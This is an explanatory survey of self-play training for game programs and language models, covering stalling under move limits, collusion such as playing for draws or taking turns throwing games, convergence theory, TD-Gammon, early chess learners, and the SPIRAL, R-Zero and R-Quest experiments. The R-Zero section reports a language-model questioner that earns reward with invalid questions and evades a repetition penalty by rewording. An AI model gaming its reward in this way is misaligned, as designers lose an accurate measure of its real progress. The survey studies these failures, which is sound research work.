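Scoring a game as a draw when it reaches a move limit is simple, but it can reward a program for stalling in a lost position. Suppose the leader has a 2% chance of finding the winning line on each move. The player who is behind then reaches a 50-move limit about 36% of the time and a 100-move limit about 13% of the time. A longer limit therefore makes stalling less rewarding but takes more computer time.

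The limit can also distort the evaluation function. If the game stops at move 100, a position that is an easy win on move 20 may be worth only a draw on move 99. Unless its input includes the move number, the program has to give the position some average of the two values, and it will learn to undervalue positions it could win with more time.

Repetition rules stop the most common form of stalling much earlier. In chess, however, repetition leads to a draw, as it did for SAL, so a losing player can aim for it. Go forbids some repetition. Its ko rule, as Shrobe (2019) explains in *AlphaGo & AlphaZero*, bans any move that returns the board to the previous position. This prevents the shortest cycle, but longer ones are still possible, so some versions of the rules forbid returning to any earlier position.

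A pass leaves the board unchanged, so a ban on repeated positions must exempt passes. The game then needs a separate rule that ends it after consecutive passes. If a programmer implements the exemption but forgets the second rule, two players can legally pass forever.

Repetition rules make the history of the game matter as well as the current position. A program given only the current position cannot detect whether a move will complete a repetition. The designer must add recent positions to its input, or at least a count of how often the current one has occurred.

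Samuel's self-play games are an early example of scoring unfinished games by who is ahead. When a game stopped before either side had won, a neutral part of the program compared the two sides' positions. If Alpha, the player that was learning, was ahead, it got the same credit as for a win, and its opponent, Beta, took over Alpha's evaluation function. If Beta was ahead, Alpha received a black mark. The losing side therefore gained nothing by delaying until the cut-off.

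This rule gives the leader no reason to finish the game. A program could win every verdict by gaining one piece and then avoiding all risk until the game stopped. The effect was probably weaker in Samuel's case, because the verdict determined only which evaluation function survived, not how Alpha adjusted its weights during play.

The verdict also depends on how well the judge evaluates the position. If the judge counts pieces, it awards a win to a player with one extra piece, even in an ending that good play would draw. It may also reward a capture just before the cut-off, even if the player would have lost two pieces just after it. A program trained on these verdicts learns to maximize its piece count, and its training results will not reveal the error. Chellapilla and Fogel played out the unfinished positions with a stronger program, which gives better verdicts but is possible only where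 a stronger program exists.

Resignation can shorten games without a move limit. Samuel's program conceded when its search showed that it was going to lose, which cut short the delaying that its sense of direction encouraged. Resigning based on an estimate is riskier, because a learner that underrates a defensible position and resigns whenever it arises never plays the moves that would correct the estimate. A designer can check for this by making the program play out a sample of resigned games and counting how many it doesn't lose.

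## Choosing the opponent

A learner can stop improving if its opponent never exploits its mistakes, even when the scoring is sensible and a rule ends every game. A copy of the learner is especially likely to miss those mistakes because it has the same weaknesses. If neither copy of a chess program has learned to attack an exposed king, neither loses games by leaving its own king exposed, so training doesn't correct the habit.

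### The meta-game of learning

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes training as a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher asks questions, which in a board game are the positions its play creates, and the student answers with moves. The teacher gains by exposing the student's weaknesses, and the student by satisfying the teacher and so avoiding further correction. Pollack and Blair call this the meta-game of learning, to distinguish it from the game the student is learning to play.

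The designer wants the student to do well outside training, against opponents it has not met. Whether the student succeeds depends on the rewards in the meta-game. A teacher rewarded whenever the student succeeds does best by asking easy questions, while one rewarded whenever the student fails may ask questions that are too hard to learn from. Self-play seems to avoid both problems because two students of equal ability teach each other.

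Pollack and Blair's own backgammon program kept a champion network, played it against slightly altered copies, and moved the champion's weights towards any copy that beat it. The copy acts as the teacher and the champion as the student. The champion changes only when it loses, so training preserves whatever makes it hard to beat. Good play makes it hard to beat, but so does steering every game into a small set of positions where a near-identical copy has no weakness to exploit. In chess or noughts and crosses, a champion could do this by playing for draws, and if it drew with every slightly altered copy, it would never change again.

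A mediocre stable state is an equilibrium of the meta-game in which both sides play badly. Pollack and Blair see the same thing in schools, when a student answers every question correctly and rewards the teacher with good evaluations for not asking harder ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two copies of a learner each choose between holding and attacking. Holding is safe but wins only when the opponent overreaches, and neither copy attacks well yet. Each cell gives the learner's expected score first.

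| | Opponent holds | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner holds** | 0, 0 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| **Learner attacks** | −0.2, +0.2 | 0, 0 |

A learner loses 0.2 by switching to attacking when both hold and gains 0.2 by switching to holding when both attack, so both end up holding. If the opponent attacks in a share m of games, holding earns 0.2m and attacking earns −0.2(1 − m), so holding earns 0.2 more however often the opponent attacks.

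However, the table describes only the learners' present skill. Suppose each game spent attacking improves the attacker's score against a holder by 0.001. After 200 such games the attacker breaks even, and after 400 it scores +0.2, so attacking is now the better choice. Over the first 200 games against a holder, the attacker loses about 20 points in total. A learner that attacks in 1% of its games needs 20,000 games to get that much practice, and one that never experiments gets none. Two copies that both kept attacking would average 0 against each other, so they could practise without a net loss, but each would score better in the short run by holding.

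A new opponent helps only if holding does badly against it. Suppose a skilled attacker joins the training and beats holders by 0.5 on average and unskilled attackers by 0.2. If the learner meets it in a share s of its games and meets holders in the rest, holding earns −0.5s on average, while attacking earns −0.2 against either opponent. Attacking is then better if s is above 0.4. Adding more holders to the pool would not make attacking better.

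### How play narrows to one region

Blair and Pollack divide the meta-game into three roles. The performer is whatever improves a candidate's play. The infiltrator is whatever helps a candidate survive by restricting the play of others, for example by spreading a habit through a population. The evaluator is the test that one learner sets for another, and corresponds roughly to the teacher.

Suppose chess games fall into region X, where the players trade queens early, and region Y, where they keep them. If most candidates in a single population are better at X, the habit of offering a queen trade spreads, which makes skill in X even more valuable. The population can get very good at X without ever learning Y.

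With two separate populations, A and B, the evaluator can break this loop. If A steers games into X, B gains by becoming good at X, and then A gains less by steering there.

But if both populations can steer, another loop appears. A's skill in X makes it worthwhile for A to choose X. When A chooses X, B benefits from skill in X, which makes it worthwhile for B to choose X too. B's choice then increases the value of A's skill in X. Blair and Pollack say that the structure of the game determines whether this loop overrides the corrective one.

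They support this account with diagrams but do not measure either loop in a training run. They acknowledge that when one program plays itself, A and B merge and the roles interact in a more complicated way, but they do not analyze that case. The argument is therefore clearest for two populations trained against each other, and applies to a program and its copy mostly by analogy.

### Forms of collusion

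In the collusion that Blair and Pollack describe, players can play for draws, keep to one style of game, or take turns throwing games. A player throws a game by making a series of bad moves early on, which gives its opponent an easy win.

If two players take turns losing on purpose, each wins one game and loses one in every two. On the usual scale this adds up to 0, the same as two draws. If a challenger must win more than half the games to replace the champion, the champion survives either way. But the record looks healthier than a run of draws because every game has a winner.

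A penalty for draws, like the one in the wrestlers' scoring, makes this arrangement more attractive, because each player then scores better from one win and one loss than from two draws. A designer who penalizes draws should therefore check how the decisive games were won.

Blair and Pollack take the idea of throwing games from a 1994 paper by Peter Angeline on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and with the usual payoffs, both do better taking turns exploiting each other than always defecting. Checkers and chess offer no such joint gain because they are zero-sum. Neither of Blair and Pollack's papers reports a board-game learner that took turns throwing games, so this form of collusion is only a possibility to check for.

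### When self-play converges to optimal play

Self-play also has mathematical support, which Pollack and Blair themselves cite. Littman (1996) proves in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* that, under certain conditions, a program can learn optimal play in a zero-sum game by playing itself.

The learner keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every move a in every position s. When a move takes the game to position s′, where the opponent is to move, the learner updates the entry as follows:

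Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r − γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward for the move, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. The maximum is over the opponent's replies, valued from its side, and the minus sign turns the opponent's gain into the learner's loss. If the old value is 0.4, the best reply is worth 0.5 to the opponent, r is 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new value is (1 − 0.1) × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315.

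The update uses the best reply in the table, even if the copy played a different one. Once the learner has discovered how to punish a mistake, the value of the mistake falls whether or not the copy keeps punishing it.

*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) gives the formal conditions. The numbers of positions and moves must be finite, and γ must be below 1. The learner must update every move in every position infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this requirement. A constant rate does not, so chance outcomes keep changing the table and it never settles.

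Under these conditions, the table converges with probability 1 to the values of perfect play. A learner that keeps trying every move in every position cannot confine itself to one region of the game, so a mediocre stable state can't last. The theorem is consistent with the meta-game of learning because it assumes that the narrowing Pollack and Blair describe does not happen.

The update rule also matters. Littman considers a learner that treats the opponent as part of its surroundings, and so updates directly from one of its own positions to the next. This learner finds the best counter to a fixed opponent, which may not be optimal play, and its values may not converge to anything meaningful if the opponent changes. Thrun's NeuroChess used a rule of similar form, adjusting its estimates towards those for positions two plies later. *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential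 Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (2021) describes a related problem with policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it. The natural version always converges for a single player but can fail with two.

Cycles of dominance, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can occur in zero-sum games. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and a learner that always switches to the best answer to its last opponent will cycle forever. Pollack and Blair therefore claim more than the theorem supports when they write that such problems are specific to games that are not zero-sum. Their claim that self-play converges holds only for what they call "appropriate use" of it.

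None of the early learners met all the conditions. MENACE came closest to having a full table, but its bead rule differed from Littman's update and could remove a move permanently.

Samuel's rote learning stored positions with scores that allowed for the opponent's best replies, but it held only about 53,000 positions and deleted those it rarely used. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game significantly. His other method adjusted the weights in a formula with 16 terms in addition to the piece count, so it scored very different positions with the same few weights. Its learning rate also stopped falling at 1/256, because Samuel wanted recent games to outweigh older ones. That is reasonable when the opponent keeps changing, but it breaks the condition that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum.

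Larger games have too many positions for a full table. Littman puts the number of backgammon positions at about 10²⁰. A computer that visited a million positions a second would need about three million years to see them all. TD-Gammon could not have met the conditions that guarantee convergence either, yet it succeeded, so breaking them does not explain why any particular learner got stuck.

### Alpha, Beta and fixed opponents

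Samuel's split into Alpha and Beta gave Alpha, the learning side, a steady opponent during each game. His earlier attempts, with one program learning on both sides, had lacked one. To get Alpha out of a dead end, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero after Alpha had received three black marks for games in which Beta won or finished ahead. Samuel called this change drastic and arbitrary.

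Samuel compared learning to searching a landscape for its highest point, where the program could get stuck on one of many lesser peaks. The black marks forced it off a peak when small adjustments no longer helped. But they would not have caught every case in which the program settled at a mediocre level, because an Alpha that kept finishing slightly ahead of an equally narrow Beta would receive no black marks.

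Alpha and Beta improved over their matches, but Samuel had also fixed several instabilities in the learning rule. One arose when he compared a new score with an old one computed before the weights had changed, which made the weights oscillate. He does not report running the corrected rule with a single program learning on both sides, so it is unclear how much separating the two players contributed to the improvement.

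Beta stayed fixed for only one game at a time. Pollack and Blair also tested opponents that stayed fixed throughout training, which were networks saved from their backgammon run after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 generations. A learner playing the weakest network improved quickly, then slowed as it began to win most games. One playing the strongest learned very slowly until its chance of winning approached 50%. On average over four runs, a learner whose opponent improved along with it did better than those trained against any of the three fixed networks. A fixed opponent may prevent the two sides from drifting into collusion, but it is too weak or too strong for much of the training.

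KnightCap avoided this problem because it played many opponents of different strengths and styles on the chess server. Unlike a pure self-play learner, it also faced opponents other than itself.

### Populations, halls of fame and leagues

A designer can get some of that variety from within training by keeping many players. Angeline and Pollack did this in 1994 with tournaments among noughts-and-crosses players. A knockout tournament with 16 players takes 15 matches, compared with 120 if everyone plays everyone. But if all 16 players hold, as in the worked example, the winner will also be a player that holds.

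Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, described in a 1997 paper, keeps champions from earlier generations and tests new candidates against them as well as against current players. A candidate can't succeed just by beating the latest champion if it can no longer beat older ones. Blair and Pollack mention the hall of fame together with fitness sharing, which splits the credit for beating an opponent among all the candidates that beat it. If ten candidates beat the same opponent, each gets a tenth of a point, but a candidate gets the full point if no other candidate beats that opponent. Fitness sharing rewards unusual skills even in a candidate that loses most of its games.

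Blair and Pollack interpret these methods as ways to change the payoffs of the meta-game and so remove opportunities for collusion, but they report no test of that interpretation. Judging by the worked example, some of the methods should help more than others. A hall of fame protects skills that the population once had, but if no past champion could punish holding, it contains only holders. Fitness sharing would give more credit to the first candidate to beat a holder, which would help it survive.

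A league extends the hall of fame by drawing training opponents from a large stock of past and present versions. Bansal and colleagues trained their wrestlers this way, against older versions of themselves. DeepMind used the best-known league to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) lists AlphaStar among systems in which researchers have observed cycling or instability, but doesn't discuss whether the league caused or cured the problem.

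Benford and Lehre's own result is about whether two competing populations keep an equilibrium once they find it. They consider a strict equilibrium, in which either player does worse by changing strategy alone. In each generation, the algorithm selects pairs of players according to their results and then randomly alters, or mutates, them. The populations keep the equilibrium for a very long time if the chance that mutation leaves a pair unchanged is above a certain threshold. Stronger selection lowers this threshold. If selection ignores results, the threshold is 1, and the populations eventually lose the equilibrium with any amount of mutation.

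The result shows how much mutation a designer can allow without losing good play once it has been found, but it applies equally to bad equilibria. In the two-strategy example, holding against holding is a strict equilibrium, so settings that reliably preserve good play would also preserve holding. More mutation makes it easier for a learner to escape bad play, but also makes it more likely to forget good play.

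### Self-play between language models

Recent work with language models has measured these failures better than work with the early programs did. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model for 400 steps to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with scores of +1, 0 and −1. The model's win rate against itself from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Another model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%.

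Liu and colleagues interpret the steady win rate in self-play as continued learning and the rising win rate against a fixed opponent as exploitation of that opponent. The win rates alone don't establish either, because two copies that had stopped improving would also win about half their games against each other, and any learner that improves will win more often against an opponent that doesn't. Liu and colleagues have better evidence from reasoning tests outside the games, where self-play led to larger gains than fixed opponents did. Performance collapsed when the model trained against a random opponent.

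The model also improved against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games before training and 56.6% after self-play on that game alone. But a player that moved at random won 24.5%, so the untrained model probably lost many games through illegal or badly formatted moves. A version trained to follow instructions, without self-play, won 52.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore be in following the format rather than in strategy.

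SPIRAL did produce one clear collapse. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, but under the simplest version of the learning rule, that reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. The model's average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

Liu and colleagues prevented this collapse by keeping a separate running average of results for each game and each side, and subtracting it from the score. For example, if the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.31, a win as first player counts as +0.69 and a win as second player as +1.31. The subtraction makes updates less noisy without changing their average. With this change, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the test average rose from 40% to 47%. Since reducing the noise was enough, the collapse looks more like a fault in the learning rule than collusion between the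 two sides.

R-Zero takes turns training two copies of a language model, a questioner (the teacher) that writes mathematics problems and a solver (the student) that answers them. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts at a problem give the same most common answer, which is meant to favor problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The solver earns a reward for giving the most common answer, since no one supplies the correct one.

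In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round and then fell. After ten rounds it was 11.57 points below where it had started.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked whether 200 questions from each of the first five rounds made sense. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The solver also gives inconsistent answers to a question with a missing condition or a contradiction, so the questioner can earn its reward without finding a real weakness. R-Zero's filter, which kept questions with intermediate agreement among the answers, lowered the share of valid questions further. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid.

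To test whether invalid questions harmed the solver, Li and colleagues trained it on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in the original version and repaired in the second. The solver scored 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired one. Because the experiment changed the questions but not the training method, it is much stronger evidence of a cause than the early papers offer. The 3.4-point gap is too small to account for the whole collapse, although a single training run can't show how such damage adds up over ten rounds.

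The questions had also become repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 questions taken from the fifth round after filtering. R-Zero penalized repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and giving each question a penalty proportional to the size of its group. But the questioner could get the same problem into a different group by rewording it, and the largest type was spread over 22 groups. If 60 of 100 questions are of one type, each gets a penalty of 0.6 when they form a single group, but only 0.03 when they are spread evenly over 20 groups.

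This resembles Blair and Pollack's narrow style of game, except that someone counted the repetitions. It also doesn't require the two sides to cooperate, because the questioner could score well by trivial means.

Li and colleagues' alternative, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions and penalizes the questioner for writing them. A frozen copy of the original model checks for repetition by comparing each question with eight others from the same batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If 10% of the batch is the same type as a given question, that question has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing. If 30% is, the chance falls to 6%. R-Quest did best in the tenth round, scoring 5.75 points above the starting model and 17.32 above R-Zero.

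The improvement came only partly from self-play. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the questions from which the solver learned what an invalid question looks like, so the two copies did not develop that standard themselves. The solver kept practising on some of the labelled questions in every round.

Rejecting invalid questions also doesn't correct wrong answers to valid ones. If six of the solver's ten attempts agree on the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a weakness of several such systems, where a model that supervises itself becomes confident in wrong solutions and can't detect the errors. *Absolute Zero* (2025) reduces the problem by having one model propose and solve programming tasks, then running code to check the answers. This gives the solver reliable feedback but doesn't by itself keep the tasks varied.

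Self-play does not always collapse, at least in short runs. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains vision-language models on material they generate themselves. Its solver's average on visual mathematics tests rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. R-Zero was also still improving at round three, and its run lasted twice as long, so these five rounds don't rule out a later decline.

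## Choosing the game, its starting positions and the amount of chance

TD-Gammon trained only by playing against itself, yet it played nearly as well as the best human backgammon players. Chess programs trained by similar methods over the next few years did much worse. Several researchers therefore looked for the explanation in backgammon itself, particularly its dice.

### How TD-Gammon learned

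In backgammon, two players each race 15 pieces in opposite directions around a track of 24 points and then off the board. Dice determine how far the pieces can move. A player who lands on a single enemy piece sends it back to the start, and two or more pieces on a point stop the opponent from landing there. The first player to take every piece off wins, so a game cannot end in a draw.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gave a neural network the rules and the number of pieces on each point, but no advice about good play. In the simplest version, the network estimates the probability that White will win, with a White win counted as 1 and a Black win as 0. After each roll, the program scores every position it can legally reach and chooses the highest score when White is to move and the lowest when Black is, so one network plays both sides.

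The program learns from the difference between successive estimates, and each difference also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. After the move at time t, the weights change by

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × [∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …].

Here P is the estimate, α is the learning rate, and ∇P is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises P fastest. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. Tesauro used 0.7, so an error counts in full for the latest position, at 70% for the one before it and at about 3% for the one ten moves back.

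Tesauro was not sure that self-play would work in backgammon. The best strategy depends on what the opponent does, and he warned that a network adapting to its own play might get stuck in "self-consistent but non-optimal strategies". The network also started with random weights, and games between random players lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people.

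*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the networks learned elementary tactics in the first few thousand games, such as hitting the opponent's pieces and not leaving their own exposed. The best network without expert advice had 40 hidden units, the intermediate elements that let a network combine its inputs in complicated ways. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989.

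The versions that challenged the best humans used Neurogammon's hand-made features as well as the raw board, and from version 2.0 they also searched two ply ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's leading players. Version 2.0 won half of its 38 games at the 1992 World Cup but lost 7 points overall, because some games count for more than one point. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

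TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed on a useful point. TD-Gammon instead split the two pieces furthest from home, and within a few years almost all tournament players had switched to its move. They would be unlikely to adopt an eccentric strategy that worked only against a copy of the program.

### The properties credited with the success

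One advantage of backgammon is that every game has a winner, so a run of draws can't leave the learner with nothing to correct. Even a network that rates every position at 0.5 ends each game 0.5 too high or too low.

The dice also make games vary. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls, so four turns can produce more than 100,000 sequences of rolls, even before counting the players' choices. Tesauro argued that in a game without chance, a self-play learner might explore only a narrow set of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that looks consistent within them. He cited Samuel's checkers program and a Go program as cases where self-play had gone wrong.

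Random play also brings a game of backgammon to a result, which the learner needs in order to learn anything. The dice force the pieces forwards, and they move back only when the opponent hits them, so even two untrained networks eventually finish. In a game such as chess, two random players may repeat a cycle of moves for as long as the rules allow.

Pollack and Blair did not think randomness was enough. They pointed to Monopoly, which has dice but where an early lead in property tends to grow. In backgammon a single roll can turn the game around, so a player who has made mistakes usually still has a chance of winning. This matters because a result is informative about a move only if the move could have affected it. If a position is lost 99% of the time whatever the player does, the loss is almost no evidence about the last move. They also thought reversals would discourage players from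 taking turns to throw games, since a few bad early moves don't give the opponent an easy win.

They measured this by having their own network play against itself. For each move number up to 120, they collected 100 games in which the two sides were still in contact, meaning the sides could still hit or block each other. They then played each game to the end from that move 200 times with different dice. The chances of winning began near 50% and spread out as the games went on, but mostly stayed between 15% and 85% while the sides were in contact.

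Those figures describe games between two copies of a mediocre player. Pollack and Blair acknowledge that games between stronger players might have fewer reversals, though they expect the effect to remain at every level.

Tesauro added that the values of backgammon positions vary smoothly. Because future dice rolls are uncertain, moving one piece by one point usually changes the chance of winning only a little, so a network can estimate the value of a new position from similar ones. In chess, a position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play, and moving one pawn by one square can change the result.

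### Learning backgammon by mutation

If backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play, a much cruder method than Tesauro's should also make progress. Pollack and Blair tested this with a network of 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights that all started at zero. All improvement came from contests between a champion network and challengers, which were copies of the champion with random noise added to the weights. Pollack and Blair used no temporal differences and did not try to work out which moves had won a game.

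At first, a challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion outright. The networks improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity", because a few games of backgammon are a poor test of which of two similar players is better. It takes about 400 games to distinguish a player that wins 55% of its games from one that wins half, with a margin of two standard errors. Pollack and Blair called the problem the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who won the world heavyweight title and held it for nine months.

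They made two changes. The players now met in pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed, which cancelled some of the luck. A successful challenger also no longer replaced the champion. Instead, each weight moved 5% of the way towards it:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger.

A worse challenger that won by luck could therefore do little damage. To pass, a challenger had to win three of four games at first, five of six after 10,000 generations, and seven of eight after 70,000.

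These rules were still noisy. The table gives the chance of passing for challengers of different strength, if the games are independent.

| Games the challenger must win | Wins 45% of games | Wins 50% | Wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| 5 of 6 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| 7 of 8 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.3% |

Under the first rule, the better challenger passes only 1.6 times as often as the worse one, so many of the champion's steps go in the wrong direction. The champion can still learn because the steps are small and slightly more of them go in the right direction. The last rule raises the ratio to 3.5 but rejects nearly every challenger, which slows learning.

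The figures are approximate because the dice are paired. Two identical networks would each win one game of every pair, so a challenger that plays exactly like the champion can never win three out of four. For challengers that play nearly the same, the true chance of passing is therefore lower than the table shows.

Pollack and Blair tested the champions against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The champions' share of wins rose from zero to about 33% by generation 20,000, then began to falter, which they attributed to drift. Contrary to their expectation, a larger share of challengers succeeded as the champion improved, and with so few games per test, the champion was changing faster than the results justified, so they made the rules stricter. After 100,000 generations, the champion won about 40% of its games against PUBEVAL.

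Pollack and Blair then tried to repeat the result. Of ten new runs with the same settings, only one produced a competitive player. In the other nine, the stricter rule took effect before enough challengers were succeeding, and it reduced their success further. When they tightened the rule only once the challengers' success rate over 1,000 generations exceeded 15%, all ten runs produced competitive players, though none quite as good as the original.

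The nine failed runs had backgammon's dice, reversals and absence of draws, but still stalled because of a badly timed selection rule. Even if these properties help self-play, they don't make it succeed under all settings.

### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair concluded that their players had reached roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and that his learning method therefore "was not essential" to his success. They had no direct comparison. Tesauro had tested those networks against a different program, Gammontool, and had let Gammontool play the final race for both sides.

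Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, ran the missing test by playing the old networks against PUBEVAL for 10,000 games each, under the same conditions as Pollack and Blair. The network with 20 hidden units, the same number as theirs, won 55.7% of its games, compared with about 40% for a typical evolved player and 45% for the best. Even a network with ten hidden units won 50.7%.

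He estimates the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale backgammon players use, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. The comparison also put his network at a slight disadvantage, because it had learned to value double-point wins, which the test did not count.

Tesauro suspected that the evolved networks had learned only a linear evaluation, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value and adds the values up. Such a formula can rate an exposed piece as bad, but not as worse in some situations than in others. Hidden units make finer distinctions possible, but only if the weights grow large enough. Each unit passes its input x through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is almost a straight line near zero. At x = 0.1, the curve and the straight line 0.5 + x/4 both give 0.525, but at x = 3 the curve gives 0.95 and the line gives 1.25. A network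 whose weights stay tiny therefore behaves much like a linear formula, however many hidden units it has.

His first piece of evidence was that PUBEVAL consists of two linear formulas, one for the race and one for everything else, so a network that had learned more than that should beat it. His second came from repeating the experiment with only the type of random noise changed. His best player won 41% of its games, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. He called the explanation a working hypothesis, and neither paper tests it by training for longer or with larger mutations.

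Part of the original argument still holds. Mutation and a crude selection rule took a network from no wins against PUBEVAL to about 40%, so a self-play learner can get that far in backgammon without temporal-difference learning. Tesauro reproduced this result and agreed that it was surprising. Tesauro's own network became considerably stronger with the same number of hidden units, so the game and the opponent do not account for the rest of its strength.

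The experiment provides less evidence about why backgammon helps, because Pollack and Blair changed the learning method but not the game. To test the game's effect, they could have kept the method and, for example, used the same list of dice rolls in every training game to see whether play narrowed. They write that hill climbing, their name for the mutation method, would "clearly fail" on other tasks of this size, but they do not report trying it on any.

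In his 1995 article, Tesauro noted that his networks learned a linear evaluation first, and that in backgammon this already beats a typical human beginner. He guessed that in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, a linear formula based on the raw board might play substantially worse than a beginner. Crude learners may therefore do well at backgammon for a reason that has little to do with draws or narrow play.

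### Three chess learners

Of the three early programs that tried to learn full games of chess, Gherrity's SAL is the least informative about self-play. Thrun describes it as similar to TD-Gammon and weaker than GNU Chess. SAL drew eight and won none of its 4,200 games against GNU Chess, so its failure can't be blamed on playing a copy of itself that never exposed its mistakes.

Thrun's own NeuroChess mixed self-play with expert knowledge. It represented the board with 175 hand-designed features. Before NeuroChess learned to evaluate positions, Thrun trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict how those features would change over the next two ply. NeuroChess used these predictions to determine which features mattered in a position. When both programs searched two ply ahead, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13%) against GNU Chess with the predictions and 239 without them.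 When GNU Chess searched four ply and NeuroChess searched two, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400.

NeuroChess began its training games with a random number of moves from grandmaster games because Thrun found that most chess positions teach very little. A player who is behind by more than a queen and a rook will almost certainly lose, so a learner that often reaches such positions wastes training time. These positions contrast with the 15% to 85% range of winning chances in backgammon. Thrun considered the choice of starting positions essential to learning in a reasonable time.

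But the expert positions taught NeuroChess a bad habit. In one published game it moved its queen to the centre of the board within the first three moves, where the opponent could attack it. Grandmasters usually put the queen there only when it is safe, so in their games a central queen goes with winning, and NeuroChess learned that having the queen in the centre was good in itself. The habit disappeared with more self-play, in which the program learned from the results of such moves, but self-play required a search for every move, which made training much slower.

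Thrun blamed the program's weakness on limited training time, features that left out part of the position, and a network that took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as GNU Chess's formula. He also doubted that the method would ever learn good openings, because information about the result has to travel back from the end of the game and some of it gets lost at each step. He did not attribute the program's weakness to draws or collusion.

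Among these programs, KnightCap provides the only direct comparison in chess between self-play and play against other opponents. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, give several reasons for its 500-point rating rise in 308 internet games. People on the server preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap's opponents got stronger as it improved. Stronger players also led it into positions that it misjudged and could not avoid. In self-play it would also reach positions it misjudged, but not necessarily the ones that matter against good opponents.

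The starting weights also mattered. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight to the value of a pawn instead of using sensible piece values, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to about 1550 after more than 1,000 internet games, even though it played varied human opponents.

The self-play version scored 11 out of 100 against the internet-trained one, which suggests slow learning more than no learning. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points lower has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). The untrained program was rated 500 points below the internet-trained version, so it should score about 5%. A score of 11% corresponds to a gap of about 360 points, which would put the gain from self-play at about 140 points. That gain is uncertain because each rating has a standard error of about 50 points and Baxter and colleagues did not play the untrained version in the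 same match.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The internet opponents were more varied than the copy, many were stronger, and none shared the program's particular weaknesses. Baxter and colleagues' explanation, that chess has no dice, is plausible. To test it, they would have had to add some random moves to the self-play version's games and see whether it caught up with the version trained on the internet.

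### Adding chance to a game that has none

A designer can make self-play more varied by changing where games start. Pollack and Blair mention that the computer scientist David Fogel did this in 1993 by forcing the opening moves. In chess, each side has 20 legal first moves, so forcing one move from each gives 400 starting positions. Two copies of a learner with fixed weights and no randomness would repeat the same game from the normal start, but could play up to 400 different games from these positions.

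Forced openings keep artificial mistakes out of the rest of each game, so the result is a fairer measure of the players' moves. But they add no variety later on. If both copies exchange queens at the first chance, they may do so from all 400 positions and learn nothing about games in which the queens stay on.

Random moves can add variety in the later stages of a game. If a program makes a random move 1% of the time in games of 80 ply, about 45% of its games will contain no random moves (0.99⁸⁰), and those games will all be identical until the weights change. At 5%, fewer than 2% of games contain none. But the average game then includes four random moves, and if one of them gives away a queen, the program may learn to undervalue the good position before it.

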